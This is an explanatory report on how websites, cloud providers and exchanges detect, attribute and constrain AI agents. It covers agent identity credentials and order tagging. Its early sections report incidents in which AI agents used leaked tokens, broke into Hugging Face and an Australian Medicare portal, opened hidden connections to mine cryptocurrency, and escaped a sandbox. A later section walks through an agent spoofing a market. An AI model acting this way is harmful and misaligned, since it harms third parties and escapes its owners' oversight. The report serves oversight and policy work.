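Hugging Face may have missed an earlier misuse of its platform. On 26 May, in an unrelated research run, OpenAI's agents used leaked login tokens to create a repository there and set up a relay to the wider internet. OpenAI mentions no alarm about this either. In July, by contrast, the agents were taking control of Hugging Face's own machines. The July case is good evidence that a company can detect an attack on itself before the attacker's owner does, but weaker evidence that a venue will notice when someone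 uses its services to attack a third party, as with the travel agent that overloads a hotel's website.

### ROME and the cloud firewall

ROME is a coding agent built by research teams affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Their technical paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that the first sign of trouble came from security equipment rather than from their training metrics.

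Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security-policy violations from servers on which a team was training an AI agent. The violations included attempts to reach resources on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated the alerts as a conventional incident, such as badly configured limits on outgoing traffic or a break-in by an outsider. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs of those episodes contained the commands that had caused the traffic. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted processors to mining, although no task had called for either.

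Explaining the traffic required both the firewall's records and the developers' logs. The firewall recorded the connections but not the agent's decisions. Those decisions were in the developers' logs from the start, but the developers had no reason to search them until the alerts gave them times to look up. The same division of labour worked in Project Hertha, and it worked here partly because the owner wanted an explanation, since mining used up computing power that the team needed for training.

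ROME is only a partial example of surveillance by a venue. The alerts came from a managed firewall, which customers use to protect their own servers, so the cloud provider was providing a service to the owner rather than policing it. The provider and the developers also belong to the same corporate group, which may have made cooperation easier. The paper covers the episode in a few paragraphs and doesn't give dates, the number of alerts or the time between the first alert and the explanation. The account drew little attention until March 2026, when an executive at another AI company posted the passage on X, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

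### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Officials said it was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). It obtained public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

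The Australian government learned from OpenAI that one of the company's agents had breached a Medicare portal. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the dates, drawing on reports by the Guardian and TechCrunch. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, about two months after the breach, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face incident. It then waited almost four weeks before emailing a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The agency read the message the next day, told the country's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The government made the breach public on 24 September.

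OpenAI told the government about the breach 84 days after it happened. About 58 of those days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, and it chose to wait the other 26. It has said that it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A duty to report within a few days could have shortened the 26-day wait, but faster detection could not have. After OpenAI's report, the agency took 12 days to contact the company for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays inside the government.

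Hugging Face unknowingly helped uncover the Medicare breach. Its detection of the July intrusion helped OpenAI connect its agents to the attack, and that incident prompted the review that found the breach. An alarm raised by one venue can lead an owner to find harm elsewhere, if the owner keeps its logs and is willing to search them.

### Detection times compared

The table adds OpenAI's alert of 27 June to the three main cases, as an example of an owner that noticed quickly.

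| Agent | Owner | First to notice | Signal | Delay | Who identified the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Several security warnings, connected by AI | About 58 hours from entry to cut-off, and 9 days to identify the owner | OpenAI, after comparing credentials with Hugging Face |
| ROME, 2025 | Alibaba-affiliated research teams | Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall | Burst of policy violations from training servers | Not stated | Known from the start; the team traced the traffic to the agent |
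| Research agent at the Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Review of old training and evaluation runs | About 2 months to notice, and 84 days to tell the government | OpenAI |
| ExploitGym agents in OpenAI's own systems, June 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Alert about network scanning | About a day after they gained administrator access | Known from the start |

The delays cover different intervals, so ranking the parties by speed would be misleading. Hugging Face's 58 hours include the time it took to respond, whereas OpenAI's one-day delay in June ends with an alert that did not lead anyone to stop the agents.

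Owners sometimes notice first. The day before it acknowledged the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI described a separate incident in which it had paused a pre-release model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Such cases are probably more common than the published record suggests, because an owner that stops its agent within minutes, before anyone outside suffers, has little reason to announce it. A venue that suspends an abusive account may never learn that an agent was using it, and incidents that nobody noticed are missing from the record. Nobody can therefore work out from these cases what share of incidents venues catch first.

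The owners and agents are also unusual. All the agents belonged to AI developers, who were training or testing them, and OpenAI had switched off some of its normal safeguards for ExploitGym. OpenAI later checked records of the incident with a review system it offers to customers, and reports that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. If so, a business using OpenAI's commercial products might have noticed the problem sooner than OpenAI did. But OpenAI ran that test itself, after it knew what had gone wrong. The owner of a savings agent at a retail broker is less expert than any of these developers, and in most cases has no security team.

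Nearly all the evidence also comes from the companies involved. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written while OpenAI was still investigating, warned that such disclosures can serve as advertising for a model's abilities. OpenAI had less to gain from publishing the alerts it failed to act on, so that part of its account is more believable. Those alerts show that even an expert owner with detailed logs may not stop its agent before an outsider has to, and the Medicare breach shows that the outsider may not notice.

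## How exchanges already label orders from trading algorithms

Tracing the agents that broke into Hugging Face back to OpenAI took nine days, because nothing in their traffic identified their owner. Securities exchanges avoid most of that work by collecting the information in advance. In the European Union, an order arrives with codes for the firm that sent it, the client it is for and, often, the program that decided on it. India's exchanges issue codes for the programs that retail customers use. China requires investors to describe their programs before they trade. The United States traces orders across its whole stock market to the customer, but not to the program. Regulators designed these systems for conventional algorithms, and the systems fit AI agents less well.

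### One order under the European rules

Suppose a pension fund has given an investment firm a discretionary mandate, which lets the firm trade for the fund without asking first. One of the firm's programs decides to buy 20,000 shares in a carmaker. A second program splits the purchase into 40 smaller orders and chooses when to send each one. The firm is a member of the exchange, so it sends the orders there directly.

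The exchange has to record who and what was responsible for each of the 40 orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) sets out the fields it must record, four of which matter most here.

| Field | What it identifies | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exchange member that submitted the order | The investment firm's legal entity identifier |
| 3 | The member's client | The pension fund's legal entity identifier |
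| 4 | The person or algorithm in the member firm that made the investment decision | The tag of the program that chose the shares |
| 5 | The person or algorithm in the member firm that handled execution | The tag of the program that split the order |

A legal entity identifier is a 20-character code from a global register of companies and other organisations. For a private client, the exchange records a national identifier instead. An algorithm tag can have up to 50 characters.

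The investment firm creates its own algorithm tags. A companion law, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590*, requires each tag to be unique to one set of code or one trading strategy, regardless of what it trades or on which market, and the firm cannot reuse the tag later for anything else. If a trader and a program, or several programs, shape the execution, the firm names only the one it considers primarily responsible, using criteria it set beforehand.

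Regulators get the tags by two routes. After a trade, the firm sends its national regulator a transaction report that identifies the deciding program in field 57 and the executing program in field 59. An order that never trades produces no transaction report, but the exchange records it, along with any change or cancellation, and gives the record to the regulator on request. These records matter because cancelled orders are important evidence of spoofing. The public price feed does not include the tags, so other traders do not see them.

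The client codes were meant to help regulators spot a client who spreads suspicious trading over several firms. If the pension fund also traded through two other members, all three members would give the same identifier for it. But each firm invents its own algorithm tags, so if three firms bought the same program from the same supplier, nothing in the exchange's records would connect their tags.

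A customer's own program does not get a tag either. The member firm fills in field 4 only if the decision was made inside the firm, and otherwise leaves it blank. An order from a private investor's AI agent therefore looks the same in that field as one the investor placed by hand. The exchange has to record only the member's immediate client, so if the investor's broker is not a member and passes the order to a firm that is, the exchange's client field identifies the broker. The regulator can usually find the investor through the transaction report, but only if the order trades.

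A broker would have to tag an agent that it ran for customers under a discretionary mandate, but probably not a ready-made agent that it offered to customers while treating each trade as the customer's own decision, as Robinhood does in America.

These rules are unlikely to change soon. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, consulted on amendments to both laws but decided in its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025) to propose none. In July 2026 it recommended that national regulators stop giving priority to a short list of optional fields, such as the one that marks short sales. The list, in ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), does not include the algorithm fields. Firms still have to keep their records for five years.

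### India's tags for retail customers

India's framework starts with the retail customers whose programs the European tags leave out. The country's markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), requires brokers to attach an identifier to every order from a trading algorithm. Unlike in Europe, the exchange issues the identifier. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) also requires a broker to get the exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers and for any later change. The exchange can then halt one algorithm's orders without halting those of the broker's other customers.

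Customers who write their own programs have to register them only if the programs send orders above a certain rate. SEBI left the rate to an industry body, and the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) gives it as 10 orders per second in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). Even below that rate, NSE treats every order that arrives through a broker's software interface as algorithmic and requires a standard tag on it. A customer's registered program may trade only for the customer and their spouse, dependent children and dependent parents.

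To keep tags from being attached to the wrong orders, brokers must give each combination of software vendor and client its own access key and accept connections only from internet addresses they have approved. Programs from commercial providers must run on the broker's servers, while customers who write their own can run them elsewhere from a fixed address. NSE also automatically rejects orders when one digit of an identification code has an invalid value. That check concerns the format, so an order with a valid tag from a different program could still get through.

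SEBI originally planned to start the framework in August 2025 but postponed it twice because brokers and software vendors needed more time to change their systems (SEBI, 2025). It has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026. Tagging took more than a year to introduce even though professional algorithms in this market already had to carry identifiers, and a market without existing identifiers would probably need longer.

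### Advance reports in China and the American audit trail

Under China Securities Regulatory Commission rules that took effect in October 2024, an investor who uses a program to generate or place orders automatically must report to a broker before trading begins. The broker checks the report and passes it to the exchange. The report covers the account, the size and source of its funds, the type of strategy, and the highest number of orders the investor expects to send per second and per day. It also gives the name, version and developer of the trading software.

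The exchanges' detailed rules, in force since July 2025, classify an account's trading as high-frequency if its orders and cancellations together reach 300 in one second or 20,000 in one day. The account's owner must then report more, including server locations, system test results and a plan for failures. Because the threshold is based on the load an account can put on the market, an AI agent that thinks for a minute and then makes one large sale would stay far below it.

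The American system, the Consolidated Audit Trail, is better at tracking an order as it moves between brokers and exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered its creation in 2012, after regulators had needed almost five months to report on the "flash crash" of May 2010. Brokers and exchanges send the database a record of every order in listed stocks and options, including its receipt by a broker and each later change, transfer, cancellation and trade. The database links these records to one another and to a coded customer identifier that is the same at every broker. If one person's agent buys a share on one exchange and sells related options on another through a different broker, regulators can link the two trades, which neither exchange could do from its own records.

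The SEC's list of required data does not include a code identifying the algorithm, so 2,000 customers whose agents run on the same model appear in the audit trail as 2,000 separate people.

By 2025 the audit trail had a budget of roughly $250 million a year, several times what the SEC had expected when it approved the plan in 2016. Brokers challenged the SEC's method of dividing this cost, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the method. The court held that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass their entire share on to brokers and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The ruling left the database in place. Earlier that year, in response to privacy objections, the SEC had stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers.

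### What goes wrong when the algorithm is an AI agent

If a private investor connected an AI agent to a brokerage account and let it trade a few times a day, the four systems would record different things about the agent.

| System | Who supplies the information about the program | What would point to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The investment firm | Nothing, because the decision was made outside the firm |
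| India | The exchange, which issues the tag | A standard tag shared with other low-rate programs |
| China | The investor, through the broker | The software's name, version and developer, reported for the account |
| United States | Nobody | Nothing, though the customer has an identifier |

A tag is useful because the program behind it behaves much the same from one week to the next. An agent with its own tag may be less consistent, because many agents run on a model that another company hosts. When that company updates the model, the agent may react differently to the same news, although its owner has changed nothing.

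ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It lists retraining a machine-learning component and replacing an outside provider among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting an algorithm. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. But the briefing is not binding, and this part of it covers testing rather than tags. A firm could retest its agent after a model update and keep the old tag because the trading strategy is the same. The firm would have a record of when the update happened, since it has to log material changes, but the exchange would see only a change in the orders carrying that tag.

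India's securities regulator, SEBI, has a stricter rule. It calls an algorithm a "black box" if its user cannot see or reproduce the logic, which describes almost any agent built on a language model. Whenever a black box's logic changes, its provider has to register it as a new algorithm and write a new research report. A new model version would presumably count as a change. It is less clear whether a customer's new instruction would. If it did, a popular agent could need thousands of registrations a day.

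Customers' instructions complicate any system for tagging AI agents, because customers can tell the same agent to do very different things. A single tag for Robinhood's ready-made agent would cover both one customer's simple purchase and another's open-ended strategy. If each set of instructions had its own tag, nearly every customer would have a different one, so the tag would reveal little beyond the customer's identity. Conventional algorithms already pose a milder version of this problem. ESMA found no common understanding of what a single strategy is, so one firm may report its trading in many securities as one strategy while another claims to have thousands. This makes it harder to identify which strategy caused a disturbance.

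The most serious gap is that the tags don't show when many accounts use the same model. If the 2,000 savers' agents all sold the same share, the tags would not help the exchange find out why. In Europe the savers' orders have no tag for the decision. If a dozen investment firms ran the agents under mandates, the exchange would have a dozen unrelated tags, even if every agent used the same model.

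### A field for the underlying model

An extra field with the name and version of the underlying model would help close this gap. Suppose one model normally accounts for 40% of agents' orders in a share, but 1,800 of the 2,000 sales came from agents that use it. The exchange would then have good reason to suspect the model, or something that mainly its users had read, and could ask the model's provider about a recent update. If the sales were spread over the models in their usual proportions, a shared news story would be the more likely cause, but the exchange could not tell the two cases apart without the field.

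The field would work better for copies of one model than for different models that behave alike. Begin and colleagues found, as did Zhang, that different models share many errors, so sorting orders by model would leave much common behaviour unexplained. A second field could record any standard instructions that a broker gives all its customers' agents. This would help identify another shared cause, since a badly worded sentence in those instructions could affect every account at once.

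Someone also has to fill in the field correctly. A broker knows which model runs its own ready-made agent, but when customers connect their own agents, the broker has to rely on what they report unless the agent can present a cryptographic credential. An agent that uses the broker's website through an ordinary browser might declare nothing.

No regulator appears to have proposed a field of this kind for individual orders. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, has come closest. Its *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) suggests that every agent able to place, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company accountable for it, and that an agent created by another agent should inherit its creator's regulatory status. The AFM also wants firms to document model versions, retraining and changes to a model's objective. These are proposals for debate, and the documents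 would stay with the firm. A regulator could use them to find the cause of a disturbance by questioning one firm after another, but the exchange still could not sort its orders by model.

Other authorities collect information about AI use from individual firms. India's brokers have to report the AI and machine-learning systems they offer or use, most recently for the period to March 2026 (NSE, *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems*, 2026). ESMA asks national regulators to check how firms consider AI in their annual self-assessments. Such reports could reveal that many firms depend on one model, but not whether that model caused the selling in a particular minute. *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets* (Lim, Singh and Stobo, 2025), a technical note for the International Monetary Fund, says regulators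 should closely monitor this kind of concentration.

ESMA wants to replace Europe's overlapping reporting systems with a single one and has not yet chosen its data fields, which makes this the best opportunity to add a model field in Europe. But the project is meant to cut the cost of reporting, and ESMA intends to keep information that supervisors use and reconsider the rest. Supporters of a model field would have to show that supervisors would use it, which is hard to do before anyone has collected the data. One exchange could test this at low cost by running a trial with a few brokers that already know which models their customers' agents run on.

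## Identity credentials for AI agents

An agent identifier is a credential that shows which agent is acting and, in some designs, for whom and with what permissions. A broker could check it instead of relying on what customers report about their agents. Researchers have proposed identifiers that would work at any venue, from a stockbroker to a hotel's website, and engineers are writing standards for them.

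### Proposals for identifiers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. Two customers' agents from the same service would have different IDs, because one agent can receive bad instructions or fall under an attacker's control while the other works normally. An ID contains a unique identifier and a set of attributes, such as safety test results, a record of earlier incidents, or links to the IDs of any agents that created the instance.

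Chan and colleagues illustrate the links with a user whose agent organises scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly on different companies' models, and each makes calls through a telephone service. If every sub-agent's ID links back to the first agent, investigators can trace any call back to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that IDs might only save time in this case, because investigators could also trace the sub-agents' internet addresses.

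IDs have a clearer advantage over existing credentials when an agent moves between venues. A website can revoke the access token of an agent that floods it with requests, but the agent can move to another site and use a different token. With a shared ID, both sites could report the same agent to the company that hosts it, which could shut it down.

The sites would first need a way to check the ID. An attacker might alter it in transit, which encrypted connections prevent, or invent one and attribute it to a reputable company, which digital signatures prevent. An attacker might also attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To prevent this, the company that hosts the agent has to bind the ID cryptographically to whatever the agent sends.

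*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) combines identifiers with real-time monitoring and activity logs. Monitoring can flag or block a harmful action as it happens without storing anything, while logs let investigators reconstruct the action later. Identifiers make both more useful because they show which agents took part in the same episode.

Chan and colleagues concentrate on the companies that host agents, because a host has all of an agent's inputs and outputs, while a venue has only what the agent sends it. But if the 2,000 savers' agents ran at three different hosts, no host would have a record of all the sales. The exchange would have that record but would not know which orders came from agents. An identifier attached to each order would give the exchange that information.

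*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from information to action. It calls for "agent infrastructure", shared systems outside the agents, and compares them to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without retraining drivers. This infrastructure would attribute actions to agents and the people behind them, shape how agents interact with others, and detect and remedy harm.

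Chan and colleagues propose attributing an agent's actions by linking the agent to a legal person. A trusted intermediary could keep that person's name private and disclose it only for good reason, as internet providers do when the police investigate a customer. To shape interactions, a venue could give agents a separate channel and close it during an incident while people continued to use the ordinary website. Remedies include systems for reporting incidents and undoing an agent's actions.

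These functions have not advanced at the same pace. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature. Chan and colleagues point out that a way to undo mistakes helps the first firm that installs it, but an identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it. That recognition requires a common standard.

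### One signed web request

The best-developed standard for websites is Web Bot Auth, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Websites now recognise automated visitors mainly by the name in their requests, which anyone can copy, or by their internet address, which may belong to a cloud with many customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an agent could instead identify itself by signing its requests. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

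Suppose a travel company uses an agent to look up the price of a room on a hotel chain's website. Before the agent sends anything, the travel company creates a pair of linked keys, a private one for making signatures and a public one for checking them. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its website. Publication proves that whoever controls that website endorses the key, but not that they are honest or that they are the company their web address suggests.

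When the agent requests the page, its software signs the request with the private key and adds three headers, which are short fields sent with the request. One contains the signature, another lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and the third gives the web address of the public key. These headers do not yet prove to the hotel chain who sent the request, because anyone can put any address in the third header.

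The hotel chain's server then fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. If it is valid, someone who held the travel company's private key signed the parts of the request that the signature covers. The signature must cover at least the name of the hotel chain's website and the address of the key. If it covers only those, anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The travel company can also make the signature cover the exact page, or the data that the agent submits.

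Finally, the hotel chain applies its own policy, which might be to block this agent if it sends more than 50 requests a second. The signature makes that policy easier to enforce because it still identifies the same company if the agent moves to another cloud server and its internet address changes.

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not establish who operates an agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The signature will often identify a service rather than one customer's agent. They advise against keys tied to individual people, because websites could use them for tracking. If an agent service signs for all its customers with a single key, a website cannot use the signature to block one customer and admit the rest.

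Even so, a signature that identifies only the service could partly make up for the lack of a model field in algorithm tags. If 1,800 of the 2,000 savers had used one company's browser agent to sell through their brokers' websites, the brokers could discover this from their records within minutes. They would still have to ask the company which model the agent ran on.

### One delegated credential

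A broker also needs to know whether a customer has allowed an agent to trade. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential for this purpose. The credential builds on the widely used protocols OAuth 2.0, which lets a calendar app read someone's airline bookings without their airline password, and OpenID Connect, which lets people log in to one website with an account from another.

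Suppose a saver wants an agent to trade shares at a broker. The saver logs in to an identity provider, a company such as Google that vouches for its users to other websites, and registers the agent there. The provider issues the saver a token, which is a small signed file. A second token describes the agent. The saver then signs a delegation token, which sets out what the agent may do. This third token contains cryptographic fingerprints of the other two, so nobody can combine one saver's permission with another saver's agent. The agent presents the tokens to the broker, which checks each part before it accepts an order.

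| Part of the credential | Entry in the example | What it proves to the broker |
|---|---|---|
| User | The saver's account at the identity provider | The provider recognised the saver's login |
| Agent | A unique identifier, with a description of the agent | This is the agent that the saver registered, though the description may be wrong |
| Scope | Trade shares in one account, up to $500 a day | The saver signed these limits |
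| Expiry | 31 December | The permission is still in date |
| Revocation | A web address where the broker can check for cancellation | The saver had not withdrawn the permission at the time of the check |

The scope is the most useful part for surveillance, because the broker can enforce it whatever happens to the agent. An attacker might trick the agent into selling everything, but the broker would refuse any order above the limit. A signed limit of $5,000 a day would also have helped the building firm whose agent paid a supplier $4,000 eleven times. The payment network would have rejected the second payment, even though the firm's own log was broken.

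South and colleagues recommend restricting the accounts, data and tools an agent can use, since ordinary software can enforce such rules reliably. An instruction such as "don't take big risks" is too vague for software to enforce. They suggest that an AI model translate the user's wishes into formal rules, which the user then approves. But the model can mistranslate those wishes, and users who have to approve many requests tend to stop reading them.

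A delegated credential proves that the saver gave permission, but not that the saver would have wanted a particular trade. It also does not reveal harm that agents cause together, since each of the 2,000 savers' agents could stay within its own limits.

Credentials work less well when one agent delegates to another. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that under ordinary OAuth, agents tend either to reuse their user's token, so a service cannot tell the agent from the user, or to hold a broad, long-lived key. If one agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way trace the permission back to the person who first gave it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes an extension to OpenID Connect that would record these chains of delegation, but it is one engineer's specification and has not been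 adopted as a standard.

The legal value of these credentials is also in dispute. Under agency law, a person can be bound by what an agent appeared to have authority to do. South and colleagues argue that a signed scope would provide evidence of the agent's authority, so that people need not rely on appearances. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) object that current protocols can show that an agent was technically authorised, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who authorised it had the right to. An employee might sign a valid token for an agent that the employer had forbidden, though investigators could still use the token to identify whom to question first. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own legal registry, but their objection does not depend on it.

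### Standards and adoption in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is behind schedule. The IETF approved the working group's charter in October 2025, with a target of April 2026 for sending the main specifications to its steering group for approval. The working group did not adopt Meunier and Major's text as a working document until 1 September 2026. The text is still a draft, and its design has changed in important ways. Earlier in 2026, for example, Meunier and Major moved an agent's identity from its key to the web address where the key is published, so that an agent can replace its keys without losing its history.

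The finished standard will cover only some venues. The charter, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, limits the work to websites meant mainly for people. It leaves the identity of the agent's user to others and excludes software interfaces, so it does not cover an agent that trades through a broker's MCP connection. Delegated credentials would suit such a connection better, but the standards for them are less advanced. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) lists several IETF drafts that would adapt OAuth for this purpose, including one for agents that act on a user's behalf. *AI Identity* described another IETF proposal as still at an early stage in April 2026.

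Neither design would be enough for an exchange to identify the agent behind an order. The broker would check the credential, but the exchange receives only what the broker passes on, so the exchange would need a field for the agent alongside the existing codes.

Technology companies are introducing identity systems for agents before the standards are complete. Microsoft's system, Entra Agent ID, reached public preview in November 2025, according to Dey and Viradecha (2026) in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*. They describe the large cloud companies' systems as proprietary, and say it is unresolved whether an agent created on one platform can prove its identity on another. An agent with a valid credential from its employer's cloud may therefore be unable to prove its identity to a hotel's website.

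Dey and Viradecha report that one registry, Agentverse, listed more than 36,000 agents in early 2026, and that over 150 organisations supported Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents find and communicate with each other. These figures are weak evidence of use, because registered agents may be idle and an organisation can support a protocol without using it much. Meunier and Major allow for deployments that still send an older form of one header, which indicates that some operators already sign web requests. None of this evidence shows what share of the agents visiting a typical website identify themselves, which is the figure a venue would most need.

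### Agents that do not identify themselves

A malicious agent, or one with a malicious owner, can leave out the signature. Meunier and Major accept this, and write that their protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. An agent can also abandon one web address and start again at another.

*IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, argues that venues can give unidentified visitors fewer permissions without shutting them out. Suppose a hotel website allows one request a second without an identifier and 50 with one. A person would hardly notice the limit. An agent collecting 100,000 prices would need almost 28 hours without an identifier and about 33 minutes with one, so its owner would have a good reason to identify it. The owner could get around the limit by spreading the requests over 50 internet addresses, but that would take money and effort.

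Rate limits do little to prevent harm that takes only a few actions, such as one large sale of shares. For such cases, Chan and colleagues suggest that venues require an ID before an AI system can make a large financial transaction. But a venue can apply this rule only to agents it recognises, and an agent that works through the customer's own browser looks much like the customer.

Researchers are trying to use fingerprinting, which relies on technical and behavioural traces, to recognise agents that do not declare themselves. Both *FP-Agent* (2026) and *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) apply it to agents that browse the web. Agents can already avoid the patterns of mouse movement and scrolling that gave away earlier bots, as Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, so the contest between detection and evasion is likely to continue.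 A missing signature does not distinguish agents from people, since nearly all human visitors lack one too.

Owners of harmless agents may also prefer not to identify them. Pattison and colleagues report that many platforms treat agents acting for a customer as malicious bots, and block them or degrade their access, often in secret. On such platforms, a signature mainly makes an agent easier to block. They want agents to declare their purpose and the person they act for, and platforms in return to disclose their rules and restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm. They write from the consumer's side, and a platform that loses advertising income to agents may see little benefit in this exchange, but if it punishes agents for identifying themselves, few will do so.

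A venue could instead reward identified agents with a faster and more reliable channel. Chan and colleagues warned in January 2025 that this incentive might not last, because agents would probably get better at using websites designed for people, which they then found difficult. By July 2026, Pattison and colleagues thought that technical ability was no longer the main obstacle. Agents can now use those websites well enough that a separate channel has to offer something more, such as higher limits or fewer interruptions.

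### False assurance, stolen keys and privacy

A venue may trust an identified agent too much. An agent with a valid credential and a long, clean record might still read a web page containing hidden instructions and follow them. Certificates of good behaviour could add some assurance, but Chan and colleagues, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, cite the discouraging precedent of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, apparently because the sites that sought certification were those with the most to gain from it.

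An identifier is useful because it lets venues accumulate evidence about an agent's behavior. If an agent has behaved well for a year under one identifier, its owner has a good record to lose, and a venue can give the agent higher limits than it gives a newcomer. This works only if new identifiers start with low limits. Otherwise, an owner with a bad record could switch to a new identifier.

Theft undermines that record because the thief can use the owner's reputation. Under Web Bot Auth, the owner of a stolen key can remove it from the public list, but other websites may keep accepting it until they refresh their saved copies, which could take up to 24 hours if they refresh daily. Meunier and Major's draft has no faster way to revoke a key. Delegated credentials can be revoked faster, provided the venue makes a fresh check for revocation each time.

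Owners can also lend their credentials. The risk to their own record should deter some of them, but a venue could still blame the wrong person for what a borrower or thief did. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. A venue that keeps other records, such as internet addresses and the timing of requests, might notice that an agent's behaviour changed when somebody else got its key.

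The last objection is that an identity provider that vouches for an agent at every site it visits can build a detailed picture of the user's life. South and colleagues discuss two ways to limit this. With verifiable credentials, a type of signed statement that the holder can disclose in part, an agent could prove, without revealing the user's name, that a real person had authorised it to book a room. The identity provider could also give each site a different pseudonym for the same user, so that sites could not combine their records.

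These protections would make some surveillance harder. If a hotel website and a broker have different pseudonyms for the same user, neither can warn the other about that user's agent, which a shared ID was meant to allow. The trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues describe is a compromise, since it could match the pseudonyms when a venue showed evidence of harm. But it would also hold a record linking people to their agents across many venues, which would be valuable to a thief or an overreaching government.

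## How exchanges watch orders and trades

Even when an exchange knows who sent an order, it still has to judge whether the order was honest, which it does through market surveillance. It stores every order message, searches the messages for patterns associated with abuse, and has analysts examine the results. Exchanges developed this method for human traders and conventional algorithms, but much of it works unchanged on AI agents because it relies on orders rather than on what the trader was thinking. It works less well when agents do harm through orders that look ordinary, or when a regulator has to prove intent.

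### One episode of spoofing, from message to referral

Suppose an owner gives an AI agent 2,000 shares to sell and tells it to get the best price it can. The exchange's order book, its list of all unfilled orders, has a best bid of $20.00, the highest price anyone is offering to pay, and a best ask of $20.02, the lowest price anyone will accept. The three best prices on each side add up to 4,000 shares wanted and 4,000 for sale. Buyers at $20.00 want 2,000 shares, so the agent could sell everything immediately. It does this instead:

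| Seconds after 10:00 | What happens | Best bid | Best ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | The agent offers 2,000 shares at $20.04 | $20.00 | $20.02 |
| 0.5 | The agent bids for 10,000 shares at $19.99 and 10,000 at $19.98 | $20.00 | $20.02 |
| 2.1 | Other traders have pushed the price up, and the agent's 2,000 shares sell at $20.04 | $20.03 | $20.05 |
| 2.3 | The agent cancels both bids | $20.03 | $20.05 |
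| 7.0 | The price has fallen back | $20.00 | $20.02 |

The agent's large bids are below the best price, so they are unlikely to trade, but other traders can see them and may conclude that somebody wants a lot of shares. Some hurry to buy, and sellers raise their prices. The agent earns $80 more than it would have by selling at $20.00. The people who bought from it paid $20.04 for shares they could have bought for $20.02 a few seconds later.

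The exchange first stores each new order, change, cancellation and trade, with its time, price, size and identity codes. Its clocks have to be accurate to a fraction of a millisecond, because the case against the agent depends on showing that the sale came just before the cancellation.

Software then rebuilds the order book by replaying the messages in sequence, adding each new order and subtracting each trade and cancellation. This gives the state of the book at any instant, which no single message contains. Here, the agent's two bids make up 20,000 of the 24,000 shares wanted at the three best prices, though an order for 10,000 shares might be unremarkable in a heavily traded stock.

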